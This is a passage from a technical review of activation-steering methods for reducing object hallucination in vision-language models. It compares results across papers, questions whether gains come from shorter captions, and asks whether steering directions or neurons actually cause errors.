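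A proper test would separately vary whether the direction comes from selected tokens or whole answers, whether it is refined, and whether it has a gate, which makes eight versions. Zhang and colleagues ran three, all with selected tokens. The two most important missing versions use a whole-answer direction, one with the same refinement alone and one with both the refinement and the gate. If these did as well as TLVS, the benefit would come from the corrected answers and the gate, and the dilution argument would matter little in practice.

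### Do the scores agree between papers?

Li and colleagues report that VISTA reduces hallucination in open-ended answers by about 40% on average. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, they report a larger drop in CHAIRs, from 46.4% to 20.4%. In the TLVS paper, VISTA lowers CHAIRs only from 46.0% to 44.6%. The baselines are almost the same, so they can't explain the gap.

VTI's results also vary widely. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Beyond Visual Enhancement*. The table shows CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. Liu and colleagues used beam search, while the last three rows and the row for VISTA's own paper use greedy decoding.

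| Results from | No steering | VTI | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, who introduced VTI | 51.0 | 35.8 | – |
| Li and colleagues, who introduced VISTA | 46.4 | – | 20.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 46.0 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
| *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* | 48.8 | 40.7 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 51.4 | 48.8 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | 52.2 | – | 38.6 |

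VTI reduced CHAIRs by 30% in its own paper, 17% in the MESA paper and 5% in Ma and colleagues' tests. Beam search explains only part of the difference, since Ma and colleagues got a 12% reduction with it. VISTA reduced CHAIRs by 56% in its own paper, 26% in Hu and colleagues' results and 3% in the TLVS paper.

Steering strength is a likely reason for the gap in VISTA's results. Li and colleagues used a strength of 0.17 for LLaVA's captions, which they tuned on 100 separate images, but only 0.01 for POPE. Using the POPE setting for captions would remove most of the effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report their strength, but their version of VISTA had a strong effect on AMBER, lowering the hallucination rate from 36.4% to 27.1% and coverage from 50.3% to 39.9%. It would be surprising if the same setting had almost no effect on CHAIR captions.

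#### Scores from different experiments

Some rows in the TLVS comparison appear to come from other papers. VTI's CHAIRs, CHAIRi and coverage (35.8%, 11.1% and 76.8%) match those in Liu and colleagues' paper, where the unsteered model had a CHAIRs of 51.0%. The TLVS baseline is 46.0%, so the comparison makes VTI look less effective than it was. TLVS reduced CHAIRs by 14.8 points from its own baseline and VTI reduced it by 15.2 points from its own, so the published results don't show that TLVS is better than VTI on this measure.

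The same thing happened with Activation Steering Decoding and visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which contrasts the model's predictions for a clean and a noisy image. Their CHAIR scores match those in Su and colleagues' paper, where the baseline was also 51.0% and VCD lowered CHAIRs to 47.8%. The TLVS table puts the same 47.8% next to a baseline of 46.0%, which makes VCD look harmful. The table's POPE score for Activation Steering Decoding, 87.87, is also Su and colleagues' F1 score instead of their accuracy, 88.01%, but this mistake is too small to matter.

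Unsteered scores depend on the decoding method. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's CHAIRs was 46.4% with greedy decoding, 49.0% with beam search and 53.2% with random sampling. The prompt, the caption length limit and the choice of images also affect the score. With 500 captions, the choice of images alone can easily shift it by two points.

The most extreme example is *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), which reports a CHAIRs of 20.4% for LLaVA-1.5 without any intervention, the same score that VISTA reached with steering. Shorter captions could explain this. The score for unsteered Qwen2.5-VL-7B also varies, from 24.0% in the TLVS paper to 36.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests, and its AMBER coverage is 51.6% in the first and 64.8% in the second.

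Methods usually do best in the papers that introduce them, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. RUDDER also did less well in Hu and colleagues' tests, where it lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 52.2% to 42.4% but did not help Qwen2.5-VL, whose CHAIRs went from 36.2% to 37.0%. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues included TLVS in their comparisons. There seems to be no independent test of TLVS, and its reported gains could also be smaller in one.

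Other methods have reached similar scores without TLVS's full procedure. MESA reached a CHAIRs of 31.0% on LLaVA using a constant direction, and DARES reached 27.8% without human-corrected answers. Both started from higher baselines than TLVS did.

### What the methods need in advance

A fair comparison should also account for the data each method uses. Most of the steering methods compared with TLVS are training-free, but TLVS learns from answers that people corrected by hand. Zhang and colleagues call TLVS a "training-free reliability knob", but only the version without refinement is training-free. That version hardly reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate when they tested it at constant strength.

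Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and proposes a more precise way to describe preparation. It has four levels:

- using the model's existing parts directly
- calibrating on examples, including choosing settings on labelled data
- training an additional part, such as a probe or controller
- updating the model itself

By this standard, even VISTA needs calibration, because Li and colleagues chose its steering strength using 100 images. VTI needs 50 images with pairs of captions. TLVS with refinement is closest to the third level, since it trains vectors but leaves the model's weights unchanged. TLVS needs labelled examples, access to the weights and repeated runs of the model, which Huang counts as separate resources because a method can use less of one and more of another.

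The comparison with DPO avoids this problem. Giving VTI's directions the same refinement on RLHF-V would make the comparison with steering methods fairer too.

### Speed, memory and general ability

Because of its gate, TLVS runs the model twice for every token. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost for LLaVA on an A100 GPU.

| | No steering | TLVS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the model per token | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
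| Time per token (ms) | 31.25 | 64.01 | 2.05 |
| Time per caption (s) | 3.34 | 6.79 | 2.04 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 13.95 | 14.03 | 1.01 |

Memory use rises by just 0.08 gigabytes because the second run adds only its own attention data, about half a megabyte per token in LLaVA. Without the image tokens, a prompt and caption totaling about 150 tokens would account for the whole increase.

The doubled time is harder to justify now that some methods run the model only once. RUDDER adds about 3% to the time per token. On LLaVA, DARES generates about 17% fewer tokens per second than RUDDER, but about 1.6 times as many as VCD, which runs the model twice. TLVS could save time by measuring the image's effect only at some steps, such as those just before a content word, but it would first need a fast way to recognize those steps.

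Steering could also make a model worse at other tasks. The TLVS paper provides little evidence about this because all five of its benchmarks measure hallucination. Li and colleagues tested VISTA on MME, which covers 14 visual and language abilities, and LLaVA's score with greedy decoding rose slightly, from 1,752 to 1,772.

An independent test of other methods was less encouraging. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three 7B models, using each method's published settings. The six include VCD and two methods that change hidden states, but not TLVS, VTI or VISTA. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions can't be answered without the image, no method improved the average score for more than one of the three models. Fine-grained perception improved by more than a point in only two of 18 results.

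Many of the changes went in opposite directions. For example, AFTER, a hidden-state method, raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on coarse perception by 7.2 points and lowered it on mathematics by 4.4. Some of these differences are probably noise, and published settings may not suit a new model. Still, Fazli and colleagues' results are a good reason to test TLVS on general tasks before using it.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

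Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, and Qwen2.5-VL, released in early 2025. The versions they used have about seven billion parameters, few enough to run on one GPU. Even DARES, from November 2026, was tested only on 7B models of this generation or older. Research on training methods has moved to newer models somewhat faster. *SARGO* (2026), for example, trains Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models to hallucinate less.

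Newer models can hallucinate less even without steering. In the TLVS paper, unsteered Qwen had a lower CHAIRs score than steered LLaVA (24.0% against 31.2%) and covered more objects (86.7% against 82.2%). For captions like these, switching models would help more than steering, without doubling the number of runs. On AMBER, however, steered LLaVA had a lower hallucination rate than unsteered Qwen (19.7% against 29.0%).

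TLVS has no published results on a model from 2026, but Ma and colleagues tested a different per-token method, AIMS, on Qwen3.5-9B. AIMS steers each attention head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. At every step, it computes a target from three vectors that represent the image, the prompt and the most recent token. Each vector gets more weight when it is more similar to the current query. AIMS then moves the query part of the way towards this target:

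new query = (1 − α) · query + α · target

Both the target and the size of the change can therefore differ from token to token, and AIMS doesn't need a second run. The table shows results in percent, with greedy decoding.

| Model | CHAIRs: no steering | CHAIRs: VTI | CHAIRs: AIMS | Coverage: no steering | Coverage: VTI | Coverage: AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.4 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
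| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 69.2 | 67.1 |

AIMS still reduced CHAIRs on Qwen3.5, the newest model, by about the same proportion as on LLaVA. But coverage fell by 7 points, compared with less than 3 for the older models. F1 also fell, from 75.9 to 73.4, whereas on LLaVA it rose from 76.8 to 78.0. AIMS needed much stronger steering on Qwen3.5, with α at 0.3 or 0.4 instead of 0.05 or 0.08.

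VTI, which uses fixed directions, didn't lower CHAIRs on Qwen3.5, although CHAIRi fell from 11.1% to 9.1%. The comparison may not be fair to VTI, because its captions averaged 356 tokens, versus 224 for the unsteered model and 250 for AIMS. Captions from two other rival methods averaged about 403 tokens, so the rivals may have been run under different settings. The table also repeats some results for one rival, MemVR, across different models, so it probably contains copying errors.

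Qwen3.5's unsteered CHAIRs of 47.4% is close to LLaVA's, even though Qwen3.5 is more than two years newer. Its captions were more than twice as long, which gave it more chances to mention something that isn't in the image.

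## Does steering correct content, or shorten and reword answers?

A model that mentions fewer objects in a caption has fewer chances to name one that isn't in the image, so a method can improve hallucination scores without making the model use the image any better. Wu and colleagues saw the extreme case while developing REVIS, where a model that writes nothing gets a perfect CHAIR score of zero.

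Suppose each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being invented. A caption with eight objects then has a 57% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with six has a 47% chance. Cutting captions from eight objects to six would lower CHAIRs by ten points, but CHAIRi would stay at 10% because the model would still invent objects at the same rate.

Both scores fall in real captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the same 400 images under three length limits. The table shows the results without any intervention.

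| Limit (tokens) | Average length (words) | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |

CHAIRi probably falls in shorter captions because invented objects tend to appear late. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that invented objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption, while real ones become rarer. The effect of length can be even larger in other models. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports about ten times as much hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones.

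In the table, each word removed lowers CHAIRs by 0.6 to 0.8 points. This gives a rough way to estimate how much of a method's improvement comes from shorter captions.

### Why does VTI shorten captions?

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, which introduced MESA, reports that LLaVA hallucinated less but also wrote less as VTI's steering strength increased. In the paper's main comparison, VTI lowered CHAIRs from 48.8% to 40.7% and average length from 98.7 to 80.3 (probably words, though the paper doesn't give a unit). In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar drop, from 96.1 words without steering to 78.3 with VTI.

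Based on Sandhu and colleagues' captions, shortening a caption by 18 words would lower CHAIRs by 12 to 14 points. VTI lowered it by 8 points, so shorter captions could account for the whole improvement. The estimate is rough because the images differ, and because a token limit cuts captions off abruptly while VTI lets them end normally. In Alvi and colleagues' tests, VTI lowered CHAIRs more, from 53.0% to 36.0%, but CHAIRi rose from 15.3% to 15.6%.

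A model ends its answer by choosing a special stop token. To find out how VTI affects this choice, the MESA researchers measured the end-of-answer margin at each decoding step:

marginₜ = highest score of any other token − score of the stop token

The margin is the score of the best other token minus the score of the stop token, so scores of 14 and 11 give a margin of 3. With greedy decoding, the model stops when the margin falls below zero. Under teacher forcing, VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption, and the researchers conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early instead of correcting them.

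The margin only affects the text when it is close to zero, which is probably rare except at the end of a sentence. A drop from 15 to 12 in the middle of a sentence doesn't change the text. The margin can also fall because the best other token loses score, as it should when steering discourages a sentence about an invented object. Stopping may then be correct. *Less is More* (2024) found that whether a model stops depends partly on how completely the text describes the image.

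VTI's coverage supports this more favourable reading. It fell only from 77.7% to 75.1% while the captions became almost a fifth shorter, so the missing text would have added few real objects. These shorter captions may suit many users, but a length limit could have a similar effect without steering.

### Same length, different words

Nullu, the other method in the diagnosis, removes the part of a model's internal representations that its developers associate with hallucination. It lowered CHAIRs to 44.8% and left the length almost unchanged at 97.8, but it made LLaVA use common words less and rare words more. In ordinary text, a plot of word frequency against frequency rank is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales (Zipf's law). Nullu made that line less steep.

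This could simply reflect a more varied vocabulary, but it could also affect the CHAIR score. CHAIR recognises only 80 object types, so a model that switches to rarer objects can invent just as many objects while CHAIR counts fewer of them. The MESA paper doesn't test this. Nullu's coverage did fall to 75.1%, the same as VTI's, even though its captions were much longer.

Captions can also become vaguer. In an example from Alvi and colleagues, unsteered LLaVA describes a street with at least nine people, at least six cars, a bus and a man carrying a nonexistent frisbee. With their method, the caption omits the frisbee but also the bus, which CHAIR apparently counts as real, and replaces the numbers with "many people" and "several cars". It also adds that drivers are "patiently waiting", which CHAIR can't check.

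Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* that repetition can also lower CHAIRi, because the metric counts every mention. A caption that names four real objects and one invented one has a CHAIRi of 20%, but naming each real object twice lowers it to 11%. In their tests on LLaVA, PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, had the lowest CHAIRi but repeated phrases 16 times as often as the unsteered model.

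### How does MESA try to avoid this?

MESA traces the problem to how earlier methods compute their steering directions. Randomly masking or blurring an image makes a model hallucinate more, but it also changes behaviour such as when the model stops generating. A direction computed from the resulting difference in activations contains both effects.

This explanation doesn't fully fit VTI, whose text directions come from pairs of accurate and hallucinated captions. If the invented objects made the hallucinated captions longer, steering away from them would also favour shorter text.

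MESA trains a small change to the image tokens that should make the model hallucinate while altering as little else as possible:

1. The researchers run the model on each original image and on several degraded versions, including a noisy one, a blurred one, one cut up and shuffled like a jigsaw, and one with no image at all. They save the model's predictions for the first token of each answer.
2. A two-layer network reads the image tokens and outputs a change to each one, with every entry limited to between −1 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed.
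3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of two losses, L_hall and L_preserve.
4. At each layer, the researchers subtract the hidden states with the change from those without it. The first principal component of these differences is the steering direction.

The losses are:

L_hall = Σₖ wₖ · KL(P_changed ‖ P_degraded,ₖ)

L_preserve = KL(P_changed ‖ P_original)

Here P_changed is the model's prediction with the altered image tokens, and k indexes the degraded versions. L_hall pulls this prediction towards those the model makes when the image is degraded. The weights wₖ are larger for degradations that change the original prediction more. The researchers compute L_hall over the 50 most probable tokens.

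L_preserve pulls the prediction back towards the original, but excludes the five most probable tokens. Those five hold about 85% of the probability, so the network can rearrange them while keeping the less likely tokens roughly as they were.

MESA adds its direction to every generated token at every layer, with a constant strength of 1.4 for captions. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 images.

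| Method | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Coverage (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

Shortening captions by five words would explain only 3 or 4 points of MESA's 18-point reduction in CHAIRs, so length doesn't account for most of the improvement. The end-of-answer margin and word frequencies also stayed close to those of the unsteered model. On Qwen-VL, CHAIRs fell from 38.7% to 29.0% with no loss of coverage, and the captions became slightly longer.

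MESA's advantage over VTI is less clear on other measures. Its captions for LLaVA are 13 words longer than VTI's but cover only 0.7 points more of the objects, so the extra words mostly describe objects already mentioned or things that CHAIR doesn't count. On AMBER, the two methods have almost the same hallucination rate (27.4% for MESA and 28.1% for VTI), though MESA covers more objects (50.4% against 47.6%). MESA also shortens captions more when the model samples at random, by 8% to 10% instead of 5%.

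#### Does the preservation loss protect length?

It isn't clear why L_preserve would keep captions long. The training uses only the first token of each answer, where a model is very unlikely to stop, so the loss can't directly preserve the model's stopping behavior at later tokens.

The ablation makes this more puzzling. With L_preserve alone, CHAIRs was 41.6% and the length 93.8, compared with 46.4% and 104.4 with L_hall alone. If the rows are labelled correctly, the loss meant to preserve behaviour reduced hallucination more and also shortened the captions. But L_preserve is lowest when the network changes nothing, so training on it alone would not teach the network to induce hallucination. The two rows may be swapped, which would also fit the paper's description of the results better.

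### A cleaner direction or a gate?

MESA has no gate, yet it lowers coverage only slightly. Constant steering with the TLVS directions also lowered coverage, and Zhang and colleagues needed a gate to restore it. A cleaner direction may therefore reduce the need for a gate. If a direction hardly affects function words or the stop token, there is less reason to turn it off at those steps.

No published study appears to have compared the two approaches under equal conditions. The MESA paper doesn't include a gated method among its baselines, and the papers on TLVS, DARES and Alvi and colleagues' method don't include MESA among theirs.

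The ablation of DARES offers some indirect evidence. Before adding its steering vector, DARES weakens the entries whose sign conflicts with the layer's attention update. With neither this adjustment nor the gate, Hu and colleagues got a hallucination rate of 6.5% on AMBER, but coverage fell from 50.9% to 17.4%. The adjustment improved both scores, raising coverage to 28.2% and lowering the hallucination rate to 4.6%, whereas the gate restored coverage but increased hallucination. However, the adjustment recovered only about a third of the lost coverage, and it is quite different from what MESA does.

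Gated steering can still shorten captions. Alvi and colleagues' method, EGDR, steers along a fixed direction when the hidden state points too far away from it, and does so more readily if the model was uncertain about the previous token. It lowered LLaVA's average caption length from 96.1 to 87.6 words, a larger drop than MESA's. A simpler gate with a fixed threshold steered at only 21% of steps, compared with 58% for EGDR, but its captions were almost as short, at 88.4 words.

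EGDR reduced CHAIRs by 45%, from 53.0% to 29.0%, but CHAIRi by only 11%, from 15.3% to 13.6%. MESA reduced both by about 36%. When CHAIRs falls much more than CHAIRi, either the captions mention fewer objects or the hallucinated objects are concentrated in fewer captions. Coverage would help distinguish the two, but Alvi and colleagues don't report it.

Researchers could compare the effect of a cleaner direction with the effect of a gate by testing VTI's and MESA's directions with and without the same gate. They would tune all four versions to the same coverage and then compare hallucination.

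### What should a fair test report?

A fair test should report caption length, coverage, and how steering affects the stop token, as well as the hallucination rate. It should also compare steered captions with unsteered ones cut to the same length, to show how much of the improvement comes from shorter captions.

Giving the original and modified models the same token limit doesn't fully match the length of their captions, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge. Their own method retrains selected attention heads and penalises object words when those heads attend too little to the image. With a limit of 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIRs from 51.3% to 21.5%, a reduction of 58%, but its captions averaged 43.7 words, compared with 84.2 for the original model. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model's captions were closer in length, at 49.5 words, and their CHAIRs was 28.0%. Compared with that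 score, 21.5% is a reduction of only 23%.

Researchers have used several ways to control for length:

- **Testing at more than one limit.** *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) used limits of 64 and 512 tokens because CHAIR depends so heavily on length.
- **Counting inventions per 100 tokens.** *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a method that slightly shortens captions, and the rate still falls. However, if inventions come late, cutting off the ends of captions lowers this rate as well.
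- **Cutting both sets of captions.** Wu, Zhang and Song compared only the first 64 tokens of steered and unsteered captions. Their method, CAS, still had a lower CHAIRs on all four models, with no loss in F1.

The last test is the most direct, but it can miss real benefits because it excludes everything after token 64. CAS steers more strongly where the unsteered model tends to hallucinate, which is mostly late in the caption. EGDR's advantage over its fixed-threshold gate was only 0.5 points of CHAIRs with a 64-token limit, compared with 3 points at 512. A better version would cut each unsteered caption to the length of the steered caption for the same image. This requires no new captions, but none of the papers on the methods in the table below reports such a test.

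| Method | Length | Coverage | End-of-answer margin | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLVS | No | Yes | No | No |
| DARES | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EGDR | Yes | No | No | Three token limits |
| CAS | Repetition rate instead | Yes, on AMBER | No | First 64 tokens |
| MESA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

DARES barely shortened LLaVA's captions on AMBER, from 75.6 to 74.5 words, so shortening can't explain much of its improvement.

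Zhang and colleagues don't report caption length for TLVS, but dividing their time per caption by their time per token gives about 107 tokens for LLaVA without steering and 106 with TLVS. Shorter captions therefore don't explain the one-third reduction in LLaVA's CHAIRs. Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIRs halved, but its coverage also fell by almost three points and the paper gives no timings for it, so shorter captions could explain part of that larger reduction.

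## Do the directions isolate what causes hallucination?

The conclusion that a steering direction captures what makes a model hallucinate combines three claims, which need different evidence. A lower hallucination score under steering is not enough to establish all three.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A signal predicts hallucination | Better predictions on new data than simple signals give, such as the model's confidence or a word's position in the caption |
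| Pushing along a direction changes hallucination | A larger change than equally strong pushes in other directions cause |
| The push changes little else | Similar length, coverage, wording and performance on other tasks |

A signal can predict hallucination without influencing it. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

Steering may reduce hallucination even if the specific direction isn't the reason, because any strong steering disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone could lower the hallucination score, for instance by shortening captions. Researchers can measure this effect by steering with random vectors of the same norm, at the same layers and strength. Suppose a method lowers CHAIRs from 46% to 31%, and random vectors lower it to 41% on average. Five of the 15 points come from the disturbance, and the other ten depend on the direction.

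Random vectors are a weak control because they are nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. A stricter control would use a direction for a real but irrelevant property, such as the difference between nouns and function words, which the TLVS direction may partly encode. Another test is to steer the opposite way, which should increase hallucination. Panickssery and colleagues' vector passed this test, since adding it made the hallucinated option more likely and subtracting it made that option less likely.

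Zhang and colleagues report neither random vectors nor reversed pushes for TLVS.

### Where does the TLVS gate steer most strongly?

Zhang and colleagues generated captions with TLVS and used CHAIR to sort the tokens into invented objects, correct objects and everything else. The gate's average steering strength was highest at invented objects, lower at correct objects and lowest at other words. The gate also tended to steer captions with an invented object more strongly than captions without one. They compared captions that mentioned similar numbers of objects, so the number of objects doesn't explain that difference.

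This pattern is evidence about the gate rather than the direction. The gate sets the steering strength by comparing predictions with and without the image, so the pattern could look much the same if the gate were multiplying random vectors.

The labels also come from captions that the model wrote with steering, so the invented objects in them are the ones that steering failed to prevent. These objects were steered more strongly than correct objects were, although most of them should have been steered weakly if stronger steering reliably removed invented objects. The gate may have applied even stronger steering to the inventions it removed. Strong steering may also have failed often, or even caused some of the inventions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to the limit on strength and to imperfect selection of steps.

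A clearer test would use captions written without steering. Researchers would label the invented objects, calculate the strength the gate would assign to each word under teacher forcing, and check whether steering makes the invented words less likely.

The model's uncertainty could explain part of the difference. One version of the TLVS cap allows stronger steering when many next words are plausible, and models are often less confident when they are wrong. Comparing invented and correct objects that the model wrote with equal confidence would show whether the gate detects anything besides uncertainty.

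The result also seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that correct object words depend more on the image than invented ones do. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different models and Ye and colleagues didn't use steered captions.

### Can the gate respond to the language prior?

The gate's pattern is surprising if the language prior causes most hallucinations, because an invented "fork" should then have a Δₜ near zero.

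A possible reply is that the gate compares the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the word the model writes. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| broccoli | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| spoon | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The image doesn't change the probability of "fork", so its Δₜ is zero. But the image makes "broccoli" much more likely than "spoon", so the KL divergence is 0.88 and the steering strength is 0.91 before the cap. Steering could be very useful here, because a small increase for "broccoli" would make it the most probable word.

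The reply fails when the image barely affects any of the candidates. The gate then steers near its minimum strength, however wrong the word is. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either situation occurs.

TLVS's gate uses all possible words, but the procedure that builds the direction uses only the Δₜ of the word in the answer. That procedure would put this "fork" in the insensitive group, even though the gate would steer strongly at the same step.

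The mismatch may help. Steering moves hidden states away from the average of the insensitive group, so it would move them away from words that the language prior produced. If TLVS also selected tokens by KL divergence, "fork" would join the sensitive group, which steering moves hidden states towards. The benefit is probably small, though, because the insensitive group also contains many correct words, such as "of" and the "bear" in "polar bear".

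### Can a probe's direction correct errors?

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested prediction and steering on the same seven text models. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes used hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. For comparison, they predicted errors from the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer.

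The table shows the AUROC for each method, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| Model | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The largest gap in favour of confidence is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. The abstract gives this gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the table.

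The probes predict errors moderately well, but confidence does better for the five largest models and needs no training. A probe's main advantage is that it can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues conclude that only the larger models have a reliable signal. The table offers little support for this, since the probe did slightly better on GPT-2 Small than on Qwen2.5-7B. Each score is also the best of five token positions, which tends to inflate the scores by chance.

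They then steered each model by adding the difference between its average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added this vector once, at one layer, just before the answer began, and tried six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

This is much less steering than most methods use. Inference-time intervention changes many attention heads at every new token, and TLVS changes nearly every layer at every step. Roy and colleagues also tried the final layer, with the same result, but they didn't steer at several positions or layers at once, so their experiment provides little evidence about per-token steering.

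The count of exactly zero corrections is also suspicious. The seven models gave roughly 2,500 wrong answers, so trying six steering strengths on each would make about 15,000 attempts at correction. Strong steering should change some answers, and a few of the new ones should be right by chance.

The result was still zero when the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. In that setting, some answers should change even without steering. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked three larger models each trivia question six times, mostly with mild random sampling. For 3% to 5% of the questions, some answers were right and others wrong.

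A fault in the code that left the answers unchanged could explain the zero. Roy and colleagues mention avoiding a software setting that made the code for reading hidden states fail silently. They don't report how many answers steering changed, or how many correct answers it made wrong. Either number would show whether the steering had any effect.

The scoring also doesn't count abstaining as an improvement. If steering made a model reply "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer, it would reduce hallucination, but the correction rate would still be zero.

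### Does changing a few neurons reduce hallucination?

A neuron in a feed-forward block produces one number, its activation. The block multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the hidden state. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination.

They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its share of the block's output at the words that gave the answer. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-neurons".

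On new trivia questions, classifiers using the selected neurons identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, 14 to 20 percentage points higher than classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The classifiers using selected neurons also did well on questions about things that don't exist, except for Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy was 43%.

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by numbers between 0 and 3. This is a form of per-token steering, because the change to the hidden state depends on how active each neuron is at that token. They measured four kinds of over-compliance:

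- accepting a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers
- following a misleading passage
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- carrying out harmful instructions

Increasing the neurons' activations generally raised over-compliance, though not always smoothly. The neurons therefore seem to affect more than factual accuracy, which counts against the idea that they isolate hallucination. Reducing their activations could also have unwanted effects, because a model less willing to follow a misleading passage may also be less faithful to a document it has to summarise.

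Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they tested prediction, but not when they turned neurons up or down, so it isn't clear how much of the resulting change depends on these particular neurons. They also acknowledge that turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination.

#### The follow-up

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search for hallucination neurons in six areas (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code), using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on, but only 0.563 in the other areas. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that signalled errors in code tended to signal correct answers to moral questions.

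Vaddi and Vaddi then scaled the selected neurons in three of the models and measured hallucination directly, on 200 new questions per area. Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

If the test covered all 3,600 combinations of question and model, +0.0019 is about seven extra wrong answers. This null result is more believable than an exact zero would be, because at least a few answers changed. The neurons predict errors but appear to have little influence on them.

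Changing a few neurons may not be enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A steering direction can reproduce the combined effect of many neurons, so it could still work where changing a few neurons doesn't.

One study of H-neurons measured over-compliance and the other measured wrong answers, so their results don't contradict each other. The follow-up isn't an exact replication, because it calculated each neuron's contribution with a different formula and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in financial news.

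Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing neurons found in one area might increase hallucination in another. But in their own scaling experiment, zeroing the neurons changed the hallucination rate in other areas by only 0.0001.

### Which errors can a vector fix?

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact or because it fails to use a fact it learned. Simhi and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of error and applied steering to each separately.

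A model counted as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts, and as not knowing it if it was wrong in all six. The models then answered the known questions again with prompts that told them to be truthful, gave the user a personality, or contained spelling mistakes. This time they got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for accurate answers.

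The steering direction for each kind of error is the difference between the average attention-head outputs for correct and wrong answers. It was added at the 48 heads that best separated the two. The table shows the percentage of wrong TriviaQA answers that steering corrected, with ranges across four kinds of prompt.

| Model | The model knew the answer | The model didn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
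| Gemma 2 9B | 18.1–21.2 | 4.7–6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4–16.8 | 4.7–7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6–18.5 | 6.2–7.4 |

Steering corrected two to four times as many errors when the model had learned the answer as when it had not. Even then, it left about four out of five errors uncorrected.

#### Why can't a vector supply a missing fact?

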